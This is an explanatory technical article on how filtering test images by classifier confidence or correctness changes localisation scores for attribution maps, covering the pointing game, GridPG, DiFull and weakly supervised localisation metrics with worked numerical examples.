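# Selecting test images by classifier confidence before scoring explanations, and what it does to localisation scores

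## What a localisation score measures and where image selection enters

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a number for each class. Attribution methods are meant to show which parts of the picture produced the number for one class, by giving every pixel a value for its importance to that class. Because the correct values are unknown, researchers commonly use a localisation test instead, which takes pictures where the object's position is known and measures how well the high values fall on the object. Many such tests first discard the pictures that the classifier misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, so the published score describes only the pictures that remain.

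### Logits and confidence

The last layer of a typical classifier produces a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

An invented three-class classifier gives a photograph logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for car. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, which sum to 63.0, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the dog logit were 7, the dog probability would be 0.992. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a large logit does not guarantee a large probability.

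Below, confidence means the probability of the target class on the single, unaltered image. The target class is the one whose output the attribution map explains, usually the image's true label. If the photograph above shows a dog, the confidence is 0.867. If it shows a cat, the confidence is 0.117, even though the classifier's top prediction is "dog". A single threshold on confidence can remove both misclassified images and those classified correctly with low confidence. With softmax, any threshold above 0.5 keeps only correctly classified images, since two classes cannot both have a probability above 0.5.

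Some classifiers use a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, instead of softmax. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) applies it to each class output separately, so the values need not sum to 1. For the three logits above, the sigmoid gives 0.982, 0.881 and 0.5. A cutoff of 0.95 would keep the dog photograph under the sigmoid but discard it under softmax.

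### Attribution maps

An attribution map $A$ assigns pixel $p$ a number $A(p)$. In methods that give signed values, a positive number marks a pixel that raises the output for the target class and a negative number one that lowers it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, sort the methods into three families:

- Gradient-based (or backpropagation-based) methods work backward through the network from the class output, typically to find how sensitive that output is to each pixel.
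- Activation-based methods, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, take a weighted sum of the network's internal feature maps, usually from the last convolutional layer.
- Perturbation-based methods cover or alter parts of the image and record how the output changes.

The output being explained is often the logit rather than the probability. For example, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) explain logits in all the localisation tests in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*. A test can therefore select images by probability but explain the logit.

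A map also exists for every class, however low the classifier's confidence in it. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of a dog and a cat to which the classifier assigned 49.6% "bull mastiff" and 0.2% "tiger cat". The method produced a map for each class, and each map marked the right animal. This is a single hand-picked example, but it shows that low confidence does not prevent a map from being computed or necessarily make it bad, so discarding such images is the tester's choice.

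### Three localisation scores

The simplest score is the pointing game, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Find the pixel with the highest value in the map. If it lies on an object of the target class, count a hit, and otherwise a miss:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Zhang and colleagues computed this for each object category and averaged over the categories. They also widened each object by 15 pixels to make the comparison fairer to very coarse maps. The score expected by chance depends on how large and how central the objects are. A baseline that always points at the middle of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a photograph collection with 20 object classes, and 27.7% on COCO, which has 80 classes and many pictures with several kinds of object. An accuracy of 70% is therefore barely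 better than this baseline on PASCAL VOC 2007 but far better than it on COCO.

Ties between pixels can greatly affect the score. Quantus, a software library for scoring explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied top pixels lies on the object. Some methods give every pixel in a patch the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels tie for first place. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead drew one of the tied pixels at random, two such methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, lost most of their advantage.

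The second score uses the whole map. Write $A^+(p)$ for the attribution at pixel $p$ with negative values set to zero, and $R$ for the region that contains the object. The score is the share of positive attribution inside the region:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

Wang and colleagues call this the energy-based pointing game. A map with the same positive value everywhere scores exactly the region's share of the image area, so the chance score varies between images. Wang and colleagues removed images in which the object filled more than half the frame, so a uniform map scores at most 0.5. On 500 of the remaining images, their method averaged 63.7% and Grad-CAM 48.1%. Danese and colleagues used industrial photographs with tiny defects. A random map averaged 0.019 on one collection, so a score of 0.2 there is about ten times chance.

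Overlap with a bounding box is the third score, and it needs an extra step, because a map is not a box. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe a common recipe: keep the pixels above 20% of the map's maximum, find the largest connected patch, and draw the tightest box around it. If $B$ is that box and $G$ the box that a human annotator drew, the score is their intersection over union (IoU):

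$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap G)}{\text{area}(B \cup G)}$$

Evaluations usually count an IoU of at least 0.5 as a success. Under this procedure, a uniform map yields the whole image as its box, so its IoU is the fraction of the image that the object's box covers. The map therefore counts as a success on every image where that fraction is at least half.

A method can lead on one of the three scores and trail on another because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues tested a plain and a contrastive version of their method with the network GoogLeNet. The contrastive version did better in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, scoring 85.1% against 79.3%, but worse on ImageNet boxes, where it failed on 57.0% of images against 38.7% for the plain version. They attribute this to the contrastive map usually marking only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for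 one pixel to hit the object but too little to fill a box.

### The grid pointing game

Bounding boxes are expensive to draw and vary in size. The grid pointing game (GridPG) avoids both problems by building the region into the picture. The tester tiles $n \times n$ images of different classes into one large image, asks for the map of one of those classes, and measures how much positive attribution lands in the matching cell. Write $P_j$ for the sum of $A^+(p)$ over the pixels of cell $j$. The score for the image in cell $i$ is then

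$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{n^2}}$$

This is the second score with the cell as the region, and its best value is 1. Every cell has the same area, so a uniform map on an $n \times n$ grid always scores $1/n^2$, which is 0.25 on the 2×2 grids of Rao and colleagues and 0.11 on the 3×3 grids of Böhle and colleagues.

This example uses one 2×2 grid with invented numbers. The target class is "dog", and each row gives the sum over the pixels in one cell.

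| Cell | Image | Sum of positive values | Sum of negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | dog | 18 | −2 |
| Top right | cat | 6 | −5 |
| Bottom left | car | 4 | −1 |
| Bottom right | teapot | 2 | −7 |

The positive values total 30, so the dog's score is 18/30 = 0.60. The last column does not affect the score because the formula sets negative pixels to zero before summing. An implementation that summed each cell first would compute a different measure. The cells would hold 16, 1, 3 and −5, and dropping the negative total would give a score of 16/20 = 0.80.

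There are three more maps for the same grid, one for each of the other classes. Suppose the cat map puts 30% of its positive attribution in the cat's cell, a score of 0.30 and barely above chance, and the car and teapot maps score 0.75 and 0.35. The four scores average 0.50. They don't have to add up to 1, because each comes from a different map.

### Localisation and faithfulness

A good localisation score does not prove that a map is faithful, meaning that the pixels it marks are the ones that drove the output. A model may rely on context outside the object, in which case a faithful map marks that context and scores lower than a misleading map that marks only the object.

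In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of brain tumours in MRI scans with and without an extra objective that makes Grad-CAM maps more consistent under flips and crops. The objective raised pointing game accuracy from 27.2% to 36.0%, and the share of attribution inside the tumour from 11.2% to 18.0%. On three tests that alter pixels in order of importance and measure the effect on the model's output, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed level. For pituitary tumours, both classifiers were right more than 94% of the time, but pointing game accuracy was under 13%. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this collection can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. These results come from one dataset and one attribution method, but they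 make it hard to treat localisation as a stand-in for faithfulness. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) claims too much for the pointing game and IoU when it lists them as measures of fidelity.

Grids reduce the dependence on boxes without removing this problem, because in an ordinary network every cell can influence every logit.

### The order of a test, and what the mean describes

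A localisation test runs in a fixed order. The GridPG experiment of Rao and colleagues can serve as the example:

1. Pool. Start from all available images, in their case the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes.
2. Selection rule. Run the classifier on each single image and keep those that pass. They kept images with a confidence of at least 0.99, separately for each model.
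3. Input. Draw four kept images of different classes at random and tile them into a grid. A test on single images skips this step.
4. Map. Compute the attribution map for a target class.
5. Score. Apply the formula for $L_i$.
6. Mean. Average the scores, here over 2,000 maps for each method.

Selection comes second, before any map exists, and no later step brings a discarded image back. Write $c_i$ for the confidence on image $i$, $t$ for the cutoff and $N_t$ for the number of images with $c_i \ge t$. For a test on single images with score $L_i$, the reported mean is

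$$\bar{L}_t = \frac{1}{N_t} \sum_{i:\, c_i \ge t} L_i$$

This is an average over images on which the classifier is already confident. It estimates how well the method localises on further images of that kind, but not on the rest of the pool. Other tests use a different condition at step 2, and their mean describes the images that meet it. *SUNY* (2023), for example, requires a correct prediction.

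The pointing game results of Zhang and colleagues show how much a mean score can change when only the images change, although they did not select images by confidence. They reported each method's score on all test images and on a difficult subset, in which the target objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. On PASCAL VOC, their contrastive method with GoogLeNet scored 85.1% on the full set and 72.3% on the subset.

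If 600 of 1,000 images pass a confidence cutoff with a mean localisation score of 0.80, and the other 400 would have averaged 0.50, the filtered score is 0.80 and the unfiltered score is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68. The selection effect is the filtered score minus the unfiltered score, here 0.12, even though the maps are the same. These figures are illustrative, and the effect could also be zero or negative, depending on how localisation varies with confidence. Testers filter because they doubt that a map can single out an object the classifier fails to recognise, but the filtered mean can't confirm this because it excludes the images in question.

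In GridPG, the selection rule applies to single images, but the map explains the classifier's output on the grid, where the classifier may behave quite differently. The tester could not require 0.99 for all four classes on the grid itself, because softmax probabilities sum to 1 and four classes can average at most 0.25. The rule also applies to every image in the grid, including the three around the target. If 60% of the pool passes, a random grid from the unfiltered pool contains four passing images only about 13% of the time (0.6 to the fourth power). Removing the filter therefore changes the surrounding images as well as the target, and either change can affect the score.

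## Reasons for keeping only confident images, and whether they hold

Three claims are used to justify filtering: that a map cannot single out an object the classifier fails to recognise, that confidently classified images contain little evidence for each other's classes, and that a low score on a misclassified image may reflect an error by the classifier rather than a flaw in the map. All three are partly right, but the second, on which GridPG depends most, has the least mathematical support.

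### Whether an unrecognised image leaves anything to localise

Böhle and colleagues make this argument in a footnote to their GridPG experiment. They expect a map to highlight a particular cell of the grid only if the classifier can classify that cell's image correctly on its own. If all the cells receive similarly low attribution, the score is random. They therefore ranked their images by the classifier's score for the true class and built grids from the top of the list. They add that this favours no method because all methods are scored on the same images.

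This reason holds for an image that gives the classifier no evidence of its class. Suppose a photograph of a dog is so dark that it raises the dog logit no more than the cat, car and teapot in the other three cells do. A perfect map would spread evenly over the four cells and score about 0.25, and the tester would learn nothing about the method.

But the argument holds only if attribution is equally low everywhere, which low confidence doesn't imply. GridPG divides by the total attribution, so its overall size doesn't affect the score. If the dog's cell holds 0.4 units of positive attribution and the other three hold 0.1 each, the score is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, the same as with 40 and 10.

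A softmax probability can also be low when the target's logit is high, because another class has an even higher logit. For example, a photograph of a tiger shark might have logits of 15 for "tiger shark", 16 for "hammerhead" and far lower values for every other class. Its confidence for "tiger shark" would be 0.27, so most cutoffs would discard it. In a grid with a teapot, a car and a cat, it may still be the only image that raises the tiger shark logit much, and a good map would highlight it. The Score-CAM photograph with the tiger cat is a real example of a good map at low confidence.

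Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, note that a classifier trained on ImageNet may have learned to tell cats from dogs but not one breed from another. Its top prediction is then often wrong, although the true class is usually among its top five, so they look at both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. A confidence cutoff discards these near misses along with the complete failures.

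The footnote's reasoning holds better for the network it was written for than for most others. That network uses a sigmoid, so a low score for a class means a low logit for that class, whereas a softmax score also depends on the other classes' logits. The values in the network's built-in maps add up to the logit, so a low logit means little net attribution, though large positive and negative values could still cancel.

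### Whether confident images hold little evidence for other classes

Rao and colleagues argue that if the classifier is confident about every image in the grid, each cell's features are positive evidence for its own class, and the other cells contain little positive evidence for that class because the classifier confidently assigns them to other classes. GridPG relies on this because it counts all positive attribution outside the target's cell as a mistake, which is fair only if nothing in the other cells raised the target's logit.

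It is possible to work out exactly what a softmax cutoff guarantees. Let the classifier give class $c$ a probability of at least $t$. The other classes share what remains, so any rival class $k$ has a probability of at most $1-t$. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, which gives

$$e^{z_c - z_k} = \frac{p_c}{p_k} \ge \frac{t}{1-t} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z_c - z_k \ge \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

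At a cutoff of 0.99, the target's logit must exceed every other logit by at least ln 99, or about 4.6. The lead is usually larger when there are many classes, because the remaining 1% is split among the other classes. If 999 other classes had equal logits, a confidence of 0.99 would require a lead of 11.5 over each.

This guarantee covers only the difference between logits. It doesn't limit $z_k$ itself, which is what a map for class $k$ usually explains. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a classifier can give "dog" a probability of 99% whether its cat logit is 0, 12 or 1,000.

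A hypothetical two-cell grid with classes $a$ and $b$ shows the effect on the score. On its own, cell A gets a logit of 18 for $a$ and 12 for $b$, so the classifier's confidence in $a$ is 0.998. Cell B gets the reverse, so both images pass a cutoff of 0.99. Rao and colleagues note that a typical convolutional network computes class scores at every position of the grid and then pools them into one logit per class. If it averages them, the grid's logit for $b$ is 15, of which cell A supplied 6 and cell B 9.

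Suppose the map for $b$ gives each cell exactly the amount it supplied. Its score is 9/15 = 0.60, where an even spread would score 0.50. The map loses 0.40 even though it is correct, because cell A contained evidence for $b$.

Adding the same constant to all the logits changes this score without changing any prediction:

| Added to every logit | Cell A, logits for a and b | Cell B, logits for a and b | Confidence in each cell's own class | Score of the exact map for b |
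|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 6 and 0 | 0 and 6 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 18 and 12 | 12 and 18 | 0.998 | 0.60 |
| +30 | 48 and 42 | 42 and 48 | 0.998 | 0.53 |

A confidence rule would keep exactly the same images in all three rows, so no cutoff can repair the problem.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove a more general version. Adding the same function of the image to every class's logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but it can arbitrarily change the logit gradients from which many methods build their maps. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses the same trick to alter a classifier so that its Grad-CAM map changes radically while its probabilities stay the same.

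Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) show the effect on GridPG in *How to Probe*. They gave a network with frozen weights two alternative final layers, which differed only by a fixed vector added to the weights of every class, so the two classifiers made the same predictions on every image. They then computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. In their illustration, one classifier scored 65.7% on GridPG and the other 11.9%.

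Srinivas and Fleuret constructed that pair to make the point, and a trained network need not look like the worse of the two. They note that the gradients of standard networks are highly structured, even though nothing in the loss requires it. But there are signs that the problem matters for trained networks too. Gairola and colleagues trained final layers with either the usual softmax loss or a sigmoid loss that penalises high logits for the wrong classes. For LRP maps on ordinary networks, the sigmoid loss raised GridPG from 52% to 92% with one set of pre-trained weights and from 19% to 51% with another. Grad-CAM showed no such consistent gain on those networks. The results fit the explanation about shifted logits but don't prove it, since the two losses also produce classifiers with different predictions.

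A cutoff on a sigmoid output has the opposite weakness. An output of at least 0.99 means the target's logit is at least about 4.6, but it doesn't limit the other classes' logits, so the same image can also score 0.99 for another class.

Classes that look alike are the most obvious case in which the assumption could fail. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners. The classifier identifies each dog correctly when given its image alone, but in the grid, the features of the lower dog influence the logit for the upper dog's breed. Occlusion, a perturbation-based method that covers one patch at a time, therefore marks both dogs. GridPG penalises this, but Rao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the map is unfaithful. Among the worst-scoring maps in their main experiment, Grad-CAM and another method similarly marked neighbouring cells that had features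 consistent with the target class. They suggest that many of these apparent failures may mark features the network actually uses. Fresz and colleagues also expect the assumption to fail for classes with very similar features.

How much this affects a mean score depends on the dataset. If, for example, a tenth of the classes were dog breeds, only about 5% of random 2×2 grids would contain two or more dogs, and the mean would barely change. On a dataset made up entirely of bird species, every grid would have the problem.

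### Separating the cells inside the network

Rao and colleagues address this by changing the network rather than the choice of images. In their DiFull ("fully disconnected") test, each image in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into logits. The logit for the dog at the top left comes only from the head for that cell. DiFull therefore guarantees the separation that filtering only makes more likely. No pixel in another cell can affect the logit, so any attribution there is an error, however similar the images are.

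Rao and colleagues used this guarantee to run a harsher test. They put images of the same class at the top left and bottom right of the grid, then computed a map for the top-left output, which only the top-left image could influence. Grad-CAM marked both images. It averages gradients over the whole grid before it weights the feature maps, so it cannot distinguish the image that influenced the output from the one that did not. In ordinary GridPG, marking both would not be an error, because both images would have contributed to the output.

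Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is a constructed setting that typical networks do not share, so it shows how a method behaves on a modified classifier rather than the deployed one. The test is also very easy for gradient-based methods, which score almost perfectly because the gradient of an output with respect to a disconnected cell is zero. On ordinary GridPG, most of these methods, applied at the input layer, were nearly as likely to put positive attribution outside the right cell as inside it. DiFull also cannot check whether a map marks the right pixels within the cell, and Rao and colleagues describe a high score as necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

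DiFull's construction confines a gradient-based map's positive attribution to the cell being scored, so the map should score close to 1 even on an image the classifier fails to recognise. The confidence filter is therefore unnecessary for keeping evidence from different cells apart, but DiFull cannot show how well such a method localises on images the classifier is unsure about. Rao and colleagues still drew their DiFull grids from confidently classified images.

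DiPart is a compromise that sends the whole grid through the convolutional layers together and separates the cells only at the final pooling step. This is closer to a normal network, but it only partly guarantees that each head is unaffected by other cells. A head can still pick up features from neighbouring cells within its receptive field (the area of the input that can influence one position in the feature map). Methods performed similarly on the two tests, though gradient-based maps localised less well on DiPart at earlier layers, where the overlap between cells matters more.

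### Whether the fault lies with the classifier or the map

The remaining argument treats filtering as an experimental control. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) warned that the quality of a map depends on the classifier as well as the method, and that a random classifier will produce random maps. Fresz and colleagues point out that, as a result, a map that spreads its attribution over the wrong cells may be either a poor map of a good classifier or an accurate map of a poor one. Discarding misclassified images removes some of the cases where the classifier is at fault.

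*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses a benchmark in which a network answers questions about simple objects in a picture, such as the colour of one of them. For some questions that the network answered wrongly, the maps show that it relied on a different object from the one in the question. These maps would score low on a localisation test even though they correctly show what the network relied on, so the paper recommends leaving wrong answers out.

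Keeping only confident images is an incomplete control, because a confident classifier can still rely on something other than the marked object. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) points out that the score is then low however good the map is. This seems to have happened with the pituitary tumours in the study by Akter and colleagues, where the classifiers were usually right but the maps rarely hit the tumour. Requiring a correct prediction would have kept nearly all of those scans.

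Filtering could even favour images that the classifier recognises by their background. Fresz and colleagues consider a dataset where every image of one class has the same background and no other class has it. The background makes the class easy to recognise, so these images would tend to pass a confidence cutoff. Their explanations would also score well in a grid, because the background lies in the correct cell, though a person looking at the map would notice the bias at once.

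Fresz and colleagues would keep the images and always read the localisation score together with the classifier's performance. This seems the better default when choosing a classifier and an attribution method as a pair, because the test then includes the classifier's failures. Leaving out images the classifier can't recognise is easier to defend when comparing attribution methods on one fixed classifier.

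Another option is to explain the predicted label instead of the true one. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) does this, arguing that using the true label brings the classifier's accuracy into the score. In its example, the network ResNet-18 mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead. The Grad-CAM map for "hammerhead" marks the shark's tail, whereas the maps for correctly classified sharks cover the whole body. The pointing game would count the tail as a hit because it is part of the animal. But nobody knows the right region for a wrong prediction. If the water had caused the mistake, a faithful map would have marked the water and been scored as a miss.

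### The case for testing on errors

The images a confidence filter removes are often the ones people want explained. In the user study behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, most participants wanted an explanation when the prediction contradicted their own expectation. They hoped to find out why, then either reject the prediction or revise their own judgement. A few would have stopped trusting the system without looking further. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues more generally that non-experts ask about a single prediction mostly because it surprised them.

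A classifier can be confident in a surprising prediction. It may give 99% probability to the wrong class, which leaves at most 1% for the true one. A cutoff on confidence in the true class therefore removes confident mistakes as well as uncertain predictions, and confident mistakes are presumably what users would most like to understand.

Explanations of misclassified images can also help developers. Böhle and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that a small network classified as a 5. The map for "3" gives negative values to a long stroke at the top of the digit, so a reader can see what counted against the right answer. GridPG counts only positive values, so it would ignore this evidence even without a confidence filter. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), which explains predictions in words rather than maps, includes an example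 where a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. The explanation included "wetland habitat", and most of the training pictures of that heron show wetlands. This points to a flaw in the training data that would have been harder to see from correctly classified herons.

Leaving wrong predictions out of a test also raises a safety concern, because the test then cannot detect the problems reported by HIVE, an earlier study with human participants cited in *CASE* (2025). HIVE found that visual explanations can increase people's trust even when the classifier is wrong, and that existing methods often give indistinguishable explanations for right and wrong predictions.

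An ordinary localisation score is still not meaningful on errors, because the right region remains unknown, so researchers have used other measures. The paper with the jay tested its explanations on 100 misclassified images per classifier by measuring how they related to the classifier's output, which requires no marked region. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), which deals with systems that find and label objects, scores localisation only on correct detections. For wrong or low-confidence detections, it measures how often the map can guide the system to a correct one. This keeps the control that filtering provides while still evaluating errors.

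Maps may still be of little use for spotting errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two classifiers on 303,768 decisions each, across the hospital that supplied the training data and two external sites. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, and asked whether this helped to identify wrong decisions once the classifier's confidence was known. Adding the map measure to an error detector based on confidence never raised the area under the curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by more than 0.011. For one of the classifiers, the relation between concentration and correctness reversed between hospitals. The experiment did not test whether maps help to explain a mistake that someone has already noticed, but the result does count against relying on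 them to flag errors. Chapagai and colleagues could obtain this result only because they kept the wrong decisions in the data.

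## Choosing the selection rule and the cutoff

Chapagai and colleagues kept every decision, right or wrong. Other testers keep only correct predictions, images above a confidence cutoff, the highest-confidence images in the pool, or images that several models all classify correctly. Each rule gives an average over a different set of images, so the choice should depend on which images the tester wants to make a claim about.

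### Keeping every image

An unfiltered score describes the whole pool of test images. It suits a test of a classifier and an attribution method that people will use together, provided the pool resembles the images they will use them on. It also doesn't require the tester to choose a cutoff. The pointing game scores that Zhang and colleagues reported on all test images are unfiltered.

Maps can still be excluded during scoring. GridPG divides by the total positive attribution, so the score is undefined for a map with no positive values. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, set the score to 0 for these maps. Dropping them instead would have added another filter that differs between attribution methods, because it would have removed failures from the average of any method that often produces entirely negative maps.

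### Keeping correct predictions

A correctness rule keeps an image if the classifier's top prediction matches the label, however small its lead over the next class. The CLEVR-XAI paper recommends this rule, and SUNY uses it. With many classes, a correct prediction can have a fairly low probability. The opening example in *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) is an ImageNet photograph that a ResNet-50 classifies as "match stick" with a probability of 0.535. If that label is correct, a correctness rule keeps the photograph, but a confidence cutoff of 0.99 discards it.

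Research on weakly supervised localisation treats misclassified images differently. The systems in this field learn from class labels alone, without boxes, and must then draw a box around the object. Two scores are standard:

- GT-known Loc ("GT" for ground truth) takes the box for the true class and counts a success if its IoU with the annotator's box is at least 0.5. The classifier's own prediction plays no part.
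- Top-1 Loc counts a success only if the box passes the same test and the classifier's top prediction is also correct.

GT-known Loc and Top-1 Loc both divide by the total number of images, so neither filters the test set. Top-1 Loc counts misclassified images as failures, whereas a filter would remove them from the average.

When one classifier supplies both the predictions and the maps, the two scores and the accuracy together reveal what a filter would have done. Write $a$ for the accuracy, $G$ for GT-known Loc and $T$ for Top-1 Loc. Then

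$$\text{success rate on correct images} = \frac{T}{a}, \qquad \text{success rate on misclassified images} = \frac{G - T}{1 - a}$$

Suppose the accuracy is 0.70, GT-known Loc is 0.62 and Top-1 Loc is 0.49. The boxes then succeed on 0.49/0.70 = 70% of the correctly classified images and 0.13/0.30 = 43% of the others. The same maps therefore score 0.49 if misclassified images are counted as failures, 0.62 if they are scored like any other image, and 0.70 if they are removed.

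### A fixed number of images or a fixed cutoff

A tester who wants only confident images can rank the pool by confidence and keep a fixed number from the top, in which case the minimum confidence depends on the pool. The tester can instead keep every image above a chosen confidence cutoff, but then the number of images is not fixed in advance.

In the CoDA-Net experiment, Böhle and colleagues ranked images by classifier confidence and arranged them in 3×3 grids. They made 500 grids from CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs in 10 classes, and 250 from TinyImagenet, which has 200 classes. For each grid, they drew nine classes at random and took the most confidently classified unused image from each. In the main text, they describe the 500 and 250 as numbers of images, but according to the supplement they are numbers of grids.

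In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) used the same procedure for another family of networks with built-in contribution maps. They built 500 grids from the "most confidently and correctly classified images" and ran the test on CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet.

The number of grids says little about how strict the selection was. Neither paper states the kept share, the fraction of the pool that passes the rule, but simple arithmetic gives it if the images came from the usual evaluation sets:

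| Dataset | Grids | Images used | Evaluation set | Kept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 4,500 | 10,000 | 45% |
| TinyImagenet | 250 | 2,250 | 10,000 | 22.5% |
| ImageNet | 500 | 4,500 | 50,000 | 9% |

The same 500 grids use nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images but only about the top-ranked 4.5 of every 50 images in an ImageNet class. If the number of grids stays fixed, a ranking rule becomes stricter as the pool grows. Doubling the ImageNet pool with similar photographs would reduce the kept share to 4.5%, and the score would describe an even more select group.

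The top-ranked images are those that a network classifies most easily, for whatever reason. Böhle and colleagues show explanations for some of the images that a B-cos network classifies most confidently. In several pictures of gondolas and golf carts, the explanation includes background that tends to occur with the class. They also show images for which the network is uncertain between two classes, where the explanations mark features that support each class. Ranking by confidence would tend to leave these uncertain images out of the localisation test.

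Rao and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.99 instead. A cutoff means the same thing whatever the size of the pool, and it guarantees a minimum confidence for every image, but it doesn't fix the share of images kept. The supplement to the earlier paper by Rao and colleagues gives the number of images they drew but not how many passed. For one ImageNet test they drew 4,000 images, so at least 8% of the 50,000 passed if they used none twice. One of their networks was a standard pre-trained VGG-11, whose accuracy Böhle and colleagues put at 69.0%. If the rule required a correct prediction, at most 69% of the images passed, so the share kept for this network could be anywhere from 8% to 69%.

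The two approaches also produce different mixtures of classes. Böhle and colleagues drew the classes first, so each class was equally likely to appear, including those the network finds hard. In a hard class, even the highest confidence may be fairly low. Rao and colleagues drew at random from all the images that passed the cutoff. If 45 of the 50 images in an easy class pass and only 5 of the 50 in a hard one, the easy class appears about nine times as often. To combine a minimum confidence with balanced classes, a tester can apply the cutoff and then draw the same number of images from each class, but must leave out any class with too few passing images.

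### Images that several models classify correctly

Bansal and colleagues studied how much attribution maps change with the settings of the attribution method, using localisation as one of their measures of accuracy. They compared four ImageNet classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to withstand small adversarial pixel changes. They drew 1,735 images at random from those in the 50,000-image validation set that all four classified correctly, and used them in every experiment.

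The least accurate model limits the size of such a pool. The ordinary networks had accuracies of 68.86% and 75.59%, and the robust ones 50.94% and 56.25%, so at most 50.94% of the images, about 25,500, could qualify. If the four models made mistakes independently, only about 15% would qualify. The true share is probably higher because classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult images.

This rule gives every model the same images, which matters when comparing models. But the score then covers only images that are easy for all of them, and adding another model can only shrink the pool. The rule also doesn't ensure high confidence, since each model only needs to rank the right class first.

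### The published protocols side by side

| Test | Rule | Amount scored | Pool | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böhle and colleagues, CoDA-Nets | Most confident unused image of each drawn class, ranked by the score for the true class | 500 grids (CIFAR-10), 250 grids (TinyImagenet), all 3×3 | CIFAR-10, TinyImagenet | A map can be expected to single out an image only if the model recognises it alone |
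| Böhle and colleagues, B-cos networks | The same ranking, with correct classification | 500 grids, 3×3 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Follows the CoDA-Net test |
| Rao and colleagues, ImageNet | Confidence of at least 0.99, separately for each model | 2,000 maps per method, 2×2 grids | 50,000 validation images | Each cell should support its own class and hold little evidence for the others |
| Rao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Correct, with confidence of at least 0.99 | 4,000 maps per method (2×2), 4,500 (3×3) | 10,000 validation images | Extends the ImageNet test |
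| Bansal and colleagues | Correct for all four models | 1,735 images | 50,000 ImageNet validation images | None given with the rule |

The stated reasons support some kind of filter, but none of them justifies a particular cutoff. For example, Rao and colleagues' argument would apply equally well to a cutoff of 0.95 or 0.999.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution methods for video classifiers using the same target and the same model predictions for every method. It also includes two controls that ignore the video's content, one marking the centre and the other marking random places. Such controls are useful after any filter. If the images classified with high confidence have larger or more central objects, the score expected by chance also rises, and a tester will notice only by running the controls on the images that remain.

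### What counts as confidence

Two testers can both write "confidence of at least 0.99" and keep different images.

What a confidence cutoff implies depends partly on the function that turns logits into probabilities. A softmax confidence above 0.5 in the true class implies a correct prediction, but a sigmoid confidence above 0.5 doesn't. B-cos networks use a sigmoid, so being confident and being correct are separate conditions for them.

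The B-cos networks also add a fixed bias to each class output before applying the sigmoid. On ImageNet the bias is ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, which gives every class a probability of 1% when the output before the bias is zero. To reach a probability of 0.99, that output must be at least 9.2. On CIFAR-10 the bias is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so an output of 6.8 is enough. The same probability cutoff would therefore require different outputs from the two networks.

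Within one class, ranking images by sigmoid probability gives the same order as ranking them by the class logit. In a B-cos network, this logit is also the sum of all the values in the contribution map, so selecting the most confident images of a class selects those whose built-in maps have the largest totals on the single image. The selection therefore depends on the maps under test, although a large total doesn't guarantee a good localisation score, which depends on where the positive values fall.

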